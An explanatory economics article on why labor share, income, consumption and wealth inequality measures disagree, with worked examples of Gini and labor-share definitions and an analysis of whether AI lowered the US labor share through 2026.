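# Why Inequality Measures Disagree, and What That Means for Tracking AI's Economic Effects

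## What do the labor share, income, consumption and wealth measures each count?

Economic inequality is the uneven division of income, consumption or wealth among people, and measures of it can disagree. In US data published in 2026, workers' share of business output fell to its lowest level on record and the richest 1 percent's share of household wealth rose to its highest, yet income inequality had narrowed. All three findings can be true because the measures behind them count different things.

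The labor share figure comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), whose series begins in 1947. The wealth figure comes from Federal Reserve estimates going back to 1989, as reported in Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026). The income finding comes from the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). According to 虎嗅网's *美国老百姓财富大赏* (2026), a Chinese commentary on that report, average income fell while the median, the income of the family in the middle, rose. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since the survey's incomes are from 2024 and the other two figures describe the spring of 2026.

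These measures disagree mostly because they differ in whether they count a yearly flow or a stock at one date, divide income between labor and capital or among households, and apply before or after taxes and transfers.

### What goes into each measure

The labor share is the part of an economy's or a sector's income that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides the compensation of workers in a sector by the value of the sector's output, and its headline series covers businesses outside farming. The labor share doesn't measure how income is divided among households. A firm that splits a $10 million payroll evenly among 100 people has the same labor share as a firm that gives half to five executives, if their output is worth the same. Most of the remaining income goes to the owners of assets as profit, interest and rent, which make up the capital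 share, but some covers depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out machines and buildings, and some goes to the government as taxes on production. Subtracting the labor share from 100 percent therefore overstates what owners get.

Household income is what a household receives in a year. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring income inequality*, a guide for policymakers, counts earnings, dividends, interest, rent, state pensions and welfare benefits. It treats pay inequality, the differences between individual workers' wages, separately. Pay can become more unequal while household incomes do not, for example if low earners live with high earners. Statisticians also have to decide whether to subtract taxes and whether to count capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets. Most income statistics leave out unrealized gains, those on assets the owner has not yet sold.

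Two people sharing a home need more income than one person does, but not twice as much, so statisticians divide household income by a number of "equivalent adults". The most common method uses the square root of household size. The EU's statistical office instead gives the first adult a weight of 1, each further adult 0.5 and each child 0.3. A couple with two children and an income of $84,000 therefore has $42,000 per equivalent adult on the square-root scale and $40,000 on the European one, compared with $21,000 per person.

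Consumption is the goods and services a household uses in a year, including the use of a home it owns. Spending only approximates consumption, because a family that pays $30,000 for a car in one year will use up the car over a decade or so. Some economists prefer consumption to income as a guide to lasting differences in living standards, because people borrow or draw on savings to get through a layoff. For the same reason, consumption inequality is usually lower than income inequality. The economist Lustig notes in *Measuring the distribution of household income, consumption and wealth* that global databases report consumption inequality for most developing countries and income inequality for rich countries and Latin America. A world ranking drawn from them may therefore compare two different things.

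Net wealth, or net worth, is the market value of a household's assets minus its debts at one date. The main US source is the Distributional Financial Accounts. According to the *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, the Federal Reserve produces them by dividing quarterly national totals for assets and debts among groups of households, using its Survey of Consumer Finances, which it runs every three years. High income and high wealth often go together, but not always. A newly qualified surgeon may earn a great deal and still owe more than she owns, while a retired couple with a paid-off house may have a low income but substantial wealth.

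### How the measures connect

Income and consumption are flows, so many dollars per year. Wealth is a stock. For any household, one identity links them:

change in wealth = income − taxes + transfers − consumption + capital gains

Income here means pay plus the return on assets, before tax and without capital gains. If realized gains are counted as income, they have to be subtracted from the last term to avoid double counting. Transfers include government benefits, gifts and inheritances. Borrowing does not appear because a loan adds the same amount to what a household owns and to what it owes.

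Consider an economy of five households, with amounts in thousands of dollars and assets that return 5 percent a year.

| Household | Wages | Wealth | Return on wealth | Income | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 100 | 5 | 65 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 400 | 20 | 100 | 85 |
| E | 100 | 1,500 | 75 | 175 | 115 |
| All | 300 | 2,000 | 100 | 400 | 320 |

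There are no taxes or transfers, nothing wears out and asset prices don't change. The labor share is 300 divided by 400, or 75 percent, and the capital share is the other 25 percent.

Households save what they do not consume, which adds 80 to their wealth over the year: 5 for C, 15 for D and 60 for E. E does three quarters of the saving but already had three quarters of the wealth, so its share is still 75 percent a year later. If the price of E's assets also rises by 10 percent during the year, E gains another 150, almost twice what all five households saved together, and its share of wealth rises to nearly 77 percent. Wages, income, consumption and the labor share do not change. Something similar has been happening in the United States, where Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise in wealth inequality mainly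 to three years of stock market gains.

### From a distribution to a single number

The most common summary of a distribution is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all households have the same. To compute it, rank the n households from lowest to highest and write x_i for the amount that the household in position i has. Then

G = 2Σ(i·x_i)/(nΣx_i) − (n+1)/n

For income in the five-household economy the calculation runs as follows.

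1. Multiply each income by its rank and add: 1×20 + 2×40 + 3×65 + 4×100 + 5×175 = 1,570.
2. Double the sum, which gives 3,140, and divide by the number of households times total income, 5×400 = 2,000. The result is 1.57.
3. Subtract (5+1)/5 = 1.2. The Gini is 0.37.

The same steps give 0.27 for wages, 0.29 for consumption and 0.68 for wealth. If one of n households had everything, the formula would give 1 − 1/n, which is 0.8 for five households and nearly 1 for a whole country. Debt can raise the figure further. If A owed 100 and owned nothing, the wealth Gini would be 0.76. Each measure also needs its own ranking of households. The order is the same for every measure in this small economy, but in a real country the richest 1 percent by wealth and the richest 1 percent by income overlap only partly.

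Because the Gini formula weights each amount by rank, the effect of moving money depends on how many places separate giver and receiver, not on how rich they are. Moving 5 of income from E to C lowers the Gini from 0.37 to 0.36, and so does moving 5 from C to A. Someone worried about great fortunes and someone worried about poverty would be unlikely to see these two transfers as equivalent.

A top share is the fraction of the total that a top group holds. E is the top fifth and has 33 percent of wages, 36 percent of consumption, 44 percent of income and 75 percent of wealth. Moving 5 from E to C lowers E's income share, but moving 5 from C to A doesn't change it.

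A percentile ratio compares two positions in the ranking. The 90–10 ratio divides the income of the household that earns more than 90 percent of the others by the income of the household that earns more than only 10 percent. IZA World of Labor gives 6.3 for US disposable income. If the richest 1 percent doubled their income, the ratio would still be 6.3, because it doesn't count incomes above the 90th percentile. The Palma ratio includes the top. It divides the income of the richest tenth by that of the poorest 40 percent, and is below 1 in the Nordic countries and about 7 in South Africa.

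Two societies can have the same Gini and very different top shares. If a society has only two classes and everyone within a class has the same income, its Gini is the upper class's share of income minus its share of the population. IZA World of Labor gives two such cases with a Gini of 0.5. In the first, half the people share all the income and the other half have none (1 − 0.5). In the second, a quarter of the people have three quarters of the income (0.75 − 0.25). The Gini is also 0.5 in a third case, where 1 percent of the people have 51 percent of the income and everyone else shares the rest equally (0.51 − 0.01). The top 1 percent's share is 2 percent in the first society, 3 percent in the second and 51 percent in the third.

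These examples are crude, but smoother and more realistic distributions have the same problem. Blair Fix, who writes the blog Economics from the Top Down, generated two societies with a Gini of 0.6, one with its inequality concentrated among the poor and the other among the rich. In the first, the top 1 percent took 7.5 percent of income and the poorest tenth got 0.1 percent. In the second, those shares were over 31 percent and 2.6 percent.

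The Gini and the top shares can disagree about which of two societies is more unequal when the societies' Lorenz curves cross. A Lorenz curve plots the share of total income going to the poorest 10 percent, 20 percent and so on up to everybody. Under perfect equality the curve is a straight diagonal. The Gini is the area between the actual curve and the diagonal, as a fraction of the triangle under the diagonal. If one society's curve lies below the other's all the way along, both measures rank that society as more unequal. Curves of different shapes can enclose the same area, and so have the same Gini, but only if they cross.

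In US household surveys, the Gini for income rose steadily from the late 1960s to the early 2000s. In the same surveys, the variance of the logarithm of income, which responds more to the bottom of the distribution, peaked around 1994 and then declined.

### Owners, workers and taxes

The effect of the capital share on household inequality depends on who owns the capital, so a labor share of 75 percent does not determine how unequal the five households are. If each household owned 400 of wealth, each would receive 20 in returns. The labor share would still be 75 percent, but the income Gini would be 0.20 instead of 0.37.

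The labor share and income inequality can even fall together. Suppose wages change to 22, 42, 62, 74 and 80, and the return on assets rises from 5 to 6 percent. Total income is still 400, and the labor share drops to 70 percent. But the income Gini also falls, from 0.37 to 0.35, because the best-paid workers lost the most in wages and E's extra 15 from its assets did not make up for the 20 it lost in pay. The US figures show the same combination, but this example shows only that it is possible, not that lower pay for high earners caused it in the US.

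Retained earnings, the profits companies keep instead of paying out, create another gap between the two kinds of measure. They are part of output, so they lower the labor share, but no household receives them as income that year and most household income data never record them. They may reach households later as dividends or through higher share prices, which appear first in wealth statistics.

Taxes and transfers also change measured income inequality. If the government took 20 percent of every income in the original five-household economy and paid each household 16 from the proceeds, the income Gini would fall from 0.37 to 0.30. The labor share would not change, because it measures how income is split before households pay income tax. The usual measure after redistribution is disposable income, meaning income after direct taxes and cash transfers. Lustig argues that this is incomplete because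 it leaves out public services such as schools and health care, as well as taxes and subsidies on what people buy. Adding free schooling and health care worth 10 to each household would lower the Gini further, to 0.26.

An estimate of "income inequality" for the same households in the same year could therefore be 0.37, 0.30 or 0.26, and all three would be legitimate. This becomes a problem when a source doesn't say which definition of income it uses. Lustig notes that in data from developing countries, it is often hard to tell whether reported income is before or after direct taxes, or before or after transfers.

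## Why are there several labor shares, and which choices change the answer?

The labor share is a fraction, and economists disagree about what belongs above the line and what belongs below it. In its simplest form it is

labor share = compensation of employees / value added

Compensation covers wages, salaries, bonuses, tips, severance and what employers pay into pension and insurance schemes. Value added is what a business sells minus what it buys from other businesses and uses up in production. Total value added for a whole country is roughly gross domestic product (GDP). But compensation leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, and value added includes money that goes to neither workers nor owners.

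*Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis 2023), a review of the evidence, reports the US accounts for 2019. GDP (Y) was $21,521 billion and compensation (C) was $11,448 billion. Taxes on production and imports, less subsidies (T), were $1,480 billion, the mixed income of unincorporated business owners (M) was $1,554 billion, and depreciation (D) was $3,480 billion. Different ways of combining these five numbers give labor shares from 53 to 76 percent.

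| Choice | Formula | US labor share, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay over GDP | C / Y | 53.2% |
| At factor cost (production taxes removed) | C / (Y − T) | 57.1% |
| At factor cost, all of business owners' income counted as pay | (C + M) / (Y − T) | 64.9% |
| At factor cost, owners' income split in the same proportion as the rest | C / (Y − T − M) | 61.9% |
| At factor cost, owners' income split, depreciation removed | C / (Y − T − M − D) | 76.3% |

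Differences in the level of the labor share do little harm if each comparison uses the same measure. The harder disputes are over the trend, because some of these choices also change how large the measured decline is.

### The self-employed

Karabarbounis gives the example of an Uber driver, whose earnings pay partly for driving and partly for the use of a car. The tax authorities see only the total, so whoever calculates the labor share has to guess the split. Across the US economy, such guesses apply to more than $1.5 trillion of income a year.

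One approach assumes that business owners' income divides between labor and capital in the same proportions as other income. If s is the labor share, then s = (C + sM) / (Y − T), which rearranges to s = C / (Y − T − M). The formula in the table therefore subtracts M in the denominator.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics does something else for its headline series. It assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees, so that

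labor share = payroll share × (1 + hours of the self-employed / hours of employees)

The payroll share is employees' compensation divided by value added. The labor share also includes the self-employed, and one way to estimate their part is to assume they earn the same hourly compensation as employees. With a payroll share of 55 percent and one self-employed hour for every ten employee hours, this gives a labor share of 60.5 percent. The self-employed worked about 14 percent of all hours in 1948 and 8.5 percent in 2012, so the amount added to the payroll share shrank over the period, regardless of how business owners' actual incomes changed.

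Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, checked this assumption against the income of unincorporated businesses. From 1981 to 1991, the Bureau's method credited the owners with more labor income than their businesses earned in total. In 1987 it credited them with 121 percent of that total, which would mean that their tools, premises and vehicles lost money. By 2012 the figure was 55 percent. The headline labor share was therefore too high in the 1980s, which exaggerates its later fall.

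Elsby and his co-authors compared the average labor share for 1948–87 with the average for 2010–12. The headline measure fell by 6.4 percentage points. The fall was 4.7 points on the assumption that owners' income has the same labor share as all other income. It was 3.6 points when owners' capital was assumed to earn the same return as other business capital and the remaining income was treated as pay. They concluded that about a third of the headline decline came from the imputation of owners' pay. The payroll share, which needs no imputation, fell by 3.9 points, so most of the remaining decline was a real change in what firms paid employees relative to what they produced.

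Karabarbounis also prefers the proportional split, but business owners underreport a lot of income. Elsby and his co-authors cite an estimate, based on Internal Revenue Service figures for 2001, that as much as 57 percent of nonfarm proprietors' income went unreported. Many researchers avoid this problem by looking only at corporations, whose owners are legally separate from the business. In the US, that covers 50 to 60 percent of GDP.

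### Taxes and depreciation

Removing production taxes from income raises the 2019 labor share by about four points but barely changes its trend. These taxes were 9.9 percent of nonfarm business income in both 1948–87 and 2010–12, according to Elsby and colleagues. They include import duties, so a large change in tariffs could change that percentage.

Depreciation has a larger effect. If d is depreciation as a fraction of value added, then

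net labor share = gross labor share / (1 − d)

If the gross share falls from 64 to 60 percent while depreciation rises from 12 to 16 percent of value added, the net share falls by only 1.3 points, from 72.7 to 71.4 percent. Depreciation has been rising in the US as firms have moved toward assets that lose their value quickly, such as computers and software. Bridgman (2014), in *Is Labor's Loss Capital's Gain?*, found that the gross share was at its lowest level on record, while the share net of depreciation and production taxes was still within its historical range.

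The US is unusual in how much its gross and net trends differ. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *Capital Depreciation and Labor Shares Around the World*, used national accounts from 1975 to 2012 to estimate trends in gross and net labor shares. In the average country, the corporate labor share fell by 9.2 points gross and 9.8 points net. When they weighted countries by size, it fell by 5.4 points gross and 3.7 net. Most of that gap came from the US, where the corporate share fell by 4.7 points gross and only 2.6 net. The net share also fell in 22 of the 24 countries where the gross share fell.

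Whether gross or net shares are better depends on the question. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, argues for net shares when the concern is who ends up with the income. He imagines an industry that produces most of its output with short-lived software. Its gross capital share is high, but the owners must keep paying to replace the software, so much of the money ends up with software engineers. The gross share is more informative for a travel agent who has lost her job to that software.

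The case against net shares is partly practical. The Bureau of Economic Analysis doesn't observe depreciation. It applies fixed rates, mostly derived from resale prices, to more than 100 types of asset, so the measured depreciation rate for the whole economy changes only when the mix of assets changes. If some equipment, such as data-center chips, lost value faster than its assumed rate, the published net labor share would be too low. Karabarbounis also points out that a net share describes one moment. Owners who reinvest most of their profits consume little today and may consume far more later.

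### Housing

Including housing lowers the labor share, and this effect has grown. Housing produces a great deal of value added with almost no paid labor. National accounts treat homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves, and count this imputed rent, minus costs, as capital income.

Rognlie studied the private economies of the G7 countries from 1948 to 2010, net of depreciation and at factor cost. Housing's contribution to the capital share rose from roughly 3 percentage points of income in 1950 to nearly 10. The contribution from all other capital fell until the 1970s and then partly recovered. In the US, the net capital share was 27.3 percent in the 1950s (5.3 points from housing and 22.0 from other sources) and 27.6 percent in the 2000s (8.2 and 19.4). On this evidence, the long-run rise in capital's share came from expensive homes and scarce land, not from machines or corporate power.

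Part of the imputed rent is arguably pay for the homeowner's own work maintaining and managing the house. Rent controls can also distort the figures if statisticians use controlled rents to estimate what owner-occupied homes would rent for. Rognlie thinks these biases affect the level more than the trend, because they would have had to grow a lot to explain a tripling.

His data also show how much the starting year matters. The average net capital share was lowest in 1975, when the Karabarbounis and Neiman data begin. A series starting that year will show a large shift away from labor, while one starting in 1950 shows the capital share falling and then recovering.

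None of this affects the Bureau of Labor Statistics' headline labor share, which leaves out owner-occupied housing and government, but it matters a good deal for labor shares calculated from GDP.

### Software and research

Until 1999, US national accounts treated a firm's spending on software much like its spending on electricity, as a cost used up in production. The Bureau of Economic Analysis then began to count software as investment, and in 2013 it did the same for research and development and for artistic originals such as films.

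Suppose a firm has sales, net of purchased inputs, of $100 million. It pays its staff $70 million, including $10 million for researchers, and the remaining $30 million is gross profit. Under the old treatment, its labor share was 70 percent. The new treatment counts the research as an output worth $10 million, which raises value added to $110 million and gross profit to $40 million. Pay is still $70 million, so the labor share falls to 63.6 percent.

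If research always made up the same fraction of output, the new definition would only lower the level of the labor share. But if the firm had once spent $2 million of its $70 million payroll on research, its labor share would have been 68.6 percent on the new definition (70 divided by 102). The revised accounts would then show a fall of 5 points that doesn't appear in the old ones.

Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, concluded from 90 years of US data that this change of treatment explains the entire observed decline in the labor share. They consider the rule that all income from intellectual property belongs to capital arbitrary and extreme, according to a passage quoted in *Has the Labor Share Declined?* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. If a researcher shares in the returns on what she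 invents, some of that income is labor income.

In an earlier version, Koh and colleagues described the explanation as holding "in a purely accounting sense". The result shows only that the fall disappears if software and research are again treated as running costs. Karabarbounis thinks they shouldn't be, because firms buy them expecting years of returns, so the profits are real and the owners do receive them. He adds that the accounts still treat advertising, brand-building and staff training as costs, and that counting those as investment would probably make the decline larger. *The Decline of the Labor Share is not Explained by the Capitalization of Intellectual Property Products* is a rebuttal of Koh and colleagues' explanation.

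Some economists would go further than Koh and her co-authors and take all investment out of the denominator. Karabarbounis considers an economy that produces $100, pays workers $60 and has $40 of profit, split evenly between dividends and new capital goods. The standard labor share is 60 percent. Leaving out investment raises it to 60/80, or 75 percent. He rejects this measure because it changes whenever companies move money between dividends and investment, even if production and pay stay the same. If companies moved $10 from investment to dividends, for example, the measure would fall to 60/90, or 67 percent.

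### Pay that looks like profit

The accounts sometimes record payment for work as a return to ownership. Owner-managers are the best-studied group. Since the Tax Reform Act of 1986, many US businesses have organized themselves as "pass-throughs", which pay no corporate income tax; their owners pay personal income tax on the profits instead. An S corporation is a pass-through that still counts as part of the corporate sector. A surgeon who owns one can take her earnings as salary or profit, and she often pays less tax if she takes them as profit. *No, the K-Shaped Economy Isn't Over*, from the newsletter Platypus Economics, notes that the tax authorities require owners to pay themselves a "reasonable wage", but owners have some latitude in deciding what that is.

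In *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022) used tax data to estimate what the corporate labor share would have been if businesses had kept the legal forms they would have had before 1986. The recorded share fell from about 63 to about 58 percent over four decades, and they attribute a third of the fall between 1978 and 2017 to the change in legal forms. In a 2019 draft, Smith and colleagues attributed about half of this effect to S corporations relabeling pay as profit. Partnerships also contribute because they are outside the corporate sector, so when a law or consulting firm with a high labor share becomes a partnership, the average for the remaining corporations falls.

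Part of the evidence comes from firms that changed their legal form. The online appendix to the published paper tracks their pay and profits as a share of sales in the four years before and after the switch, and interprets the changes as relabeled wages. The effect is concentrated in mid-sized service firms. Zidar and Zwick, who co-wrote the paper, updated the work in 2026. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, in economist Jared Bernstein's newsletter econjared, reports that they still attribute about a third of the decline to relabeling, with most of the missing pay in professional services, finance and health care.

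Paying employees in company shares raises a similar problem. Suppose an engineer receives an option to buy 10,000 shares at $10 and uses it when they trade at $50, for a gain of $400,000. With an ordinary ("non-qualified") option, the national accounts record $400,000 of compensation in the year she uses it, which may be long after she did the work. With an "incentive" option, which has a tax advantage, they record no compensation, because the tax system treats the gain as a capital gain. Karabarbounis cites an estimate that between a third and a half of stock options receive capital gains treatment.

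That estimate comes from *Human Capitalists*, by Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan, which proposes counting the value of new share and option grants as pay when companies make them. Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026) quotes the paper's main results for US manufacturing. Equity made up 36 percent of compensation in 2010–19 among employees who receive substantial amounts of it. Adding equity to wages reduces the fall in the manufacturing labor share since the 1980s by 32 percent. High-skilled workers' wages fell from 17 to 11 percent of value added, and counting their equity pay almost eliminates that fall.

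These numbers are for manufacturing and can't simply be applied to other sectors. The type of gain also matters. The value of a grant is payment for work. If the engineer keeps shares after she is free to sell them, any further increase is a return on investment, like any other investor's. The blog post's title is fair for the grant and for gains made before she can sell, but less so for later gains.

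Share-based pay can also raise the measured labor share. During the dot-com boom, when many technology workers exercised options, the payroll share rose and then fell back. Elsby and his co-authors traced about half of the movement between 1998 and 2003 to a few industries in technology and investment banking, which produced only a small part of the economy's output.

Correcting for profit shifting by US multinationals makes the long-run decline in the labor share larger. These companies book some of their profits in low-tax countries by moving the ownership of patents and other intangible assets abroad. Karabarbounis cites work by Guvenen and co-authors, who reassigned these profits to the US and found that the labor share fell by almost one additional percentage point between 1987 and 2008.

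### How much of the decline survives

These corrections should not be added together, because they apply to different measures and some overlap. Elsby and his co-authors remove a third of the decline in the Bureau of Labor Statistics headline share by changing the treatment of sole proprietors and partners. Smith and his co-authors remove a third of the decline in the corporate share, which includes no sole proprietors. The equity correction is for manufacturing. The intellectual property result overlaps with the gross-versus-net question, since software accounts for much of the growth in depreciation. Some combination of corrections could eliminate the decline, but that combination would need its own defense.

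Karabarbounis calculated six versions on a consistent basis from 1946 to 2022. He estimated each trend in four ways and took the median.

| Version of the US labor share | Fall, 1946–2022 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Whole economy, owners' income split like the rest | 6.5 |
| Whole economy, owners earn what employees earn | 9.3 |
| Housing excluded | 4.5 |
| Government excluded | 8.4 |
| Estimated return on government assets added | 5.1 |
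| Corporations only | 7.2 |

All six series fall, though the sizes of the falls differ by a factor of two. They agree best on the recent period, with each declining by 1.8 to 3.3 points per decade between 1996 and 2022. However, all six use the revised accounts, so none of them can be used to answer the objection about software and research.

The decline was also widespread. The labor share fell in 16 of 20 US industries between 1987 and 2021, and by almost 12 points in manufacturing. Almost all of the aggregate fall took place within industries, so a shift from labor-intensive to capital-intensive industries can't explain it. The labor share also fell in 13 of the world's 16 largest economies, all but Brazil, Russia and the United Kingdom. Across 27 countries that produce about half of world GDP, the average labor share, weighted by size, fell 5.9 points between 1980 and 2019.

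Karabarbounis takes this breadth as evidence against explanations based on measurement, since India and France are unlikely to have changed their housing sectors or tax laws in the same way at the same time. This is a good argument against purely American explanations, such as the 1986 tax reform. It is weaker against the intellectual property explanation, because international accounting standards also began counting software, and later research, as investment, and many countries adopted them.

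The corporate sector is harder to compare across countries than within the US, because elsewhere it can include some housing and some businesses that would be classified as unincorporated in the US. Gutiérrez and Piton argued in 2020 that after adjusting for these differences, the labor share outside housing had been fairly stable in most large rich economies, with the US the main exception. If they are right, "the global decline of the labor share" is partly a decline in the US and partly a rise in housing income elsewhere. Karabarbounis does not think removing housing improves the measure, because housing income is still income to somebody. Better data won't settle that part of the disagreement, because it is about what the measure is for.

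Researchers also disagree about why the labor share fell. The abstract of Karabarbounis and Neiman's first paper on the subject, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The global decline of the labor share* (2013), attributes about half of the fall to cheaper investment goods. Elsby and his co-authors found little sign of this across US industries. The payroll share fell most in industries where import competition grew most. That relationship could account for 3.3 points of the 3.9-point fall, although they stress that it is a correlation.

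A falling labor share also doesn't mean that investment in machines and buildings has become more rewarding. Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, estimated what firms needed to pay for their capital by multiplying its value by the return investors require. He found that profit beyond that cost rose to offset the fall in labor's share, while the cost itself did not.

### Why it doesn't measure inequality between households

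A labor share averages over all workers. According to Bernstein, its growth rate equals the growth of average pay, minus inflation, minus productivity growth. If average pay rises by 1 percent after inflation and productivity rises by 2.5 percent, a labor share of 60 percent drops by about 0.9 percentage points. The rule is exact only if inflation is measured for what businesses produce rather than for what workers buy. The typical worker's pay is not part of this calculation, and average pay can keep up with productivity because a few people at the top are doing extremely well.

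The US labor share understated the rise in income inequality in the decades up to 2010 because it includes the pay of top earners. Elsby and colleagues calculated from tax records that the bottom 90 percent of employees received 75 percent of all payroll compensation in 1948 but 54 percent in 2010. They give the example of a technology company chief executive who spent ten months in the job and collected $13 million in compensation, $7.2 million in severance, shares worth $3.56 million and a $2.4 million bonus, all of which counted toward the labor share. Without the top 1 percent, the labor share fell from just above 60 percent before the 1980s to about 50 percent in 2010, a much bigger drop than in the headline labor share.

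AI engineers' pay also counts as labor income. If a company replaces 50 customer service workers earning $60,000 each with one engineer earning $3 million, and its output doesn't change, its labor share stays the same even though pay that went to 50 people now goes to one.

Conversely, much capital income goes to people who are not usually thought of as capitalists. The accounts treat the dividends a pension fund collects for retired teachers as capital income, along with the imputed rent of a bus driver who owns her home. Rognlie notes that housing ownership is relatively broad. A rise in the capital share caused by housing would probably affect households quite differently from an equal rise caused by corporate profits.

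Karabarbounis still expects a falling labor share to go with rising income inequality, because households' holdings of capital are more unequal than their earnings. This seems right as a tendency, but the pass-through correction is a reason for caution in inferring one from the other. Reclassifying a surgeon's income from profit to pay raises the labor share without changing how much she takes home.

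## Has AI lowered the US labor share?

Up to early 2026, AI had probably not lowered the US labor share by enough to measure. The share has fallen sharply since then, but tariffs, an oil shock and a decline that began long before modern AI also affect it, and economists disagree about how much of the recent fall, if any, is due to AI.

The dispute began when the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026) that the labor share of nonfarm businesses was 52.8 percent, the lowest since the series started in 1947. The share peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), and was still 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). Most of the fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which most people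 in this dispute treat as the start of the AI boom.

### The record low and its revisions

The 52.8 percent figure is out of date. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) published its annual update of the national accounts on September 30, and BLS then raised its estimate of second-quarter growth in hourly pay from 2.6 to 4.0 percent a year. BLS's *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Preliminary* (2026) put the labor share at 53.0 percent in the third quarter and called that the lowest in the series. If so, the second-quarter share must now be above 53.0 percent.

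The size of the decline can be calculated from two indexes in the same release, because the labor share equals the labor cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit. Between the second and third quarters, the unit labor cost index fell from 124.6 to 124.4 and the price index rose from 132.0 to 132.7, so the ratio fell by about 0.7 percent. Since the third-quarter share was 53.0 percent, the second-quarter share was about 53.4 percent. The same method gives 54.5 percent for 2024 and 53.9 percent for the third quarter of 2025.

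| Quarter | Labor share as published earlier | Implied by the November data |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| First quarter 2026 | 54.1%, then 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 52.9%, then 52.8% | 53.4% |
| Third quarter 2026 | – | 53.0% |

The labor share fell by 0.9 percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but single revisions have moved it by about half a point. Old figures also stay in use after they are revised. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr used 52.8 percent in a speech published on November 12, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), but BLS had replaced that figure a week earlier. BLS is due to revise the third-quarter figure on December 8.

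### Why the press reports different shares

Newspapers have reported several other "labor shares" for the same months. They differ mainly in what goes into the fraction.

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 53.0%, third quarter | Employees' pay and benefits plus estimated pay of the self-employed, nonfarm businesses only | Value of nonfarm business output |
| 49.6%, third quarter | Pay and benefits of all employees, including government workers | Gross domestic income |
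| 41.2%, mid-2026 | Wages and salaries without benefits | GDP |
| 54.7%, second quarter | "Wages" | "National income", with no formula given |

The 49.6 percent figure, from Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), is employees' share of gross domestic income, which is all the income earned in producing GDP. 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which that share is below half. Counting government workers raises the share, because government output consists largely of pay. Counting the rental value of homes as income lowers it, and so does leaving self-employed earnings out of workers' share.

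This ratio was 51.7 percent in 2022, 51.5 in 2023, 51.4 in 2024 and 50.9 in 2025, according to *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026) in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. Most of the fall since ChatGPT's release came between 2024 and 2025.

It is harder to tell what the 54.7 percent figure measures. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, took it from the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and called it a share of national income, then compared it with past shares of GDP. National income is roughly gross domestic income minus depreciation. As a share of national income, employees' pay and benefits would have been about 60 percent in the second quarter, and wages alone about 50 percent, so neither matches. The figure may cover only corporations, whose labor share was about 58 percent in 2017, but that is a guess.

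### Removing the tariffs

A tariff is part of the price of what businesses sell, so it counts toward the value of their output, but the money goes to the government. When tariffs rise, the labor share falls even if workers and owners earn what they did before. US customs duties ran at $85.9 billion a year in the third quarter of 2024 (FRED, *Federal government current tax receipts*, 2025). They peaked at $364.3 billion at the end of 2025 and were $326.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (FRED, *Federal government current tax receipts*, 2026).

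Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, argues in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that this correction removes the recent decline. When he took production and import taxes out of the denominator for private nonfarm businesses, he found no fall between ChatGPT's release and the first quarter of 2026. He doesn't dispute the earlier decline, which he puts at about 8 points between 2000 and 2022. He also allows that AI's effect may be hidden inside particular industries or may need more time to appear. He calls a decline in the labor share the "surefire marker" of AI agents' adoption, and he expects one eventually because agents can replace some workers almost perfectly and are getting cheaper fast.

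The national accounts for the whole economy give a similar result. The calculation below is for the third quarter of 2025, after most of the tariff rise.

1. Find gross income. Employees received $15,777 billion at an annual rate, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Income* (2025). That was 51.4 percent of gross domestic income, as reported in Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026), so the total was about $30.7 trillion.
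2. Find production and import taxes. They were $2,290 billion in FRED's figures, or 7.5 percent of the total.
3. Remove them, which leaves 92.5 percent of gross income.
4. Divide 51.4 by 92.5. Workers' share is 55.6 percent.

In 2024, before the tariff rise, production taxes were 6.7 percent of gross domestic income, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025). Wages were 42.8 percent and benefits 9.1 percent, so pay totaled 51.9 percent. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, by DiSalvo and York, economists at the Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank.

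| Percent of gross domestic income | 2024 | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits | 51.9 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| Production and import taxes | 6.7 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Income left without those taxes | 93.3 | 92.5 | 93.0 |
| Pay as a percentage of what is left | 55.6 | 55.6 | 54.2 |

All three columns use the accounts as they stood before the September update. Tariffs explain the whole decline up to the third quarter of 2025, but no longer do by the second quarter of 2026. The Tax Foundation's tax figure is net of subsidies and the figures in the other two columns are not, so the last column slightly exaggerates the drop. But production taxes would have had to exceed 9 percent of gross income for the corrected share to stay at 55.6 percent.

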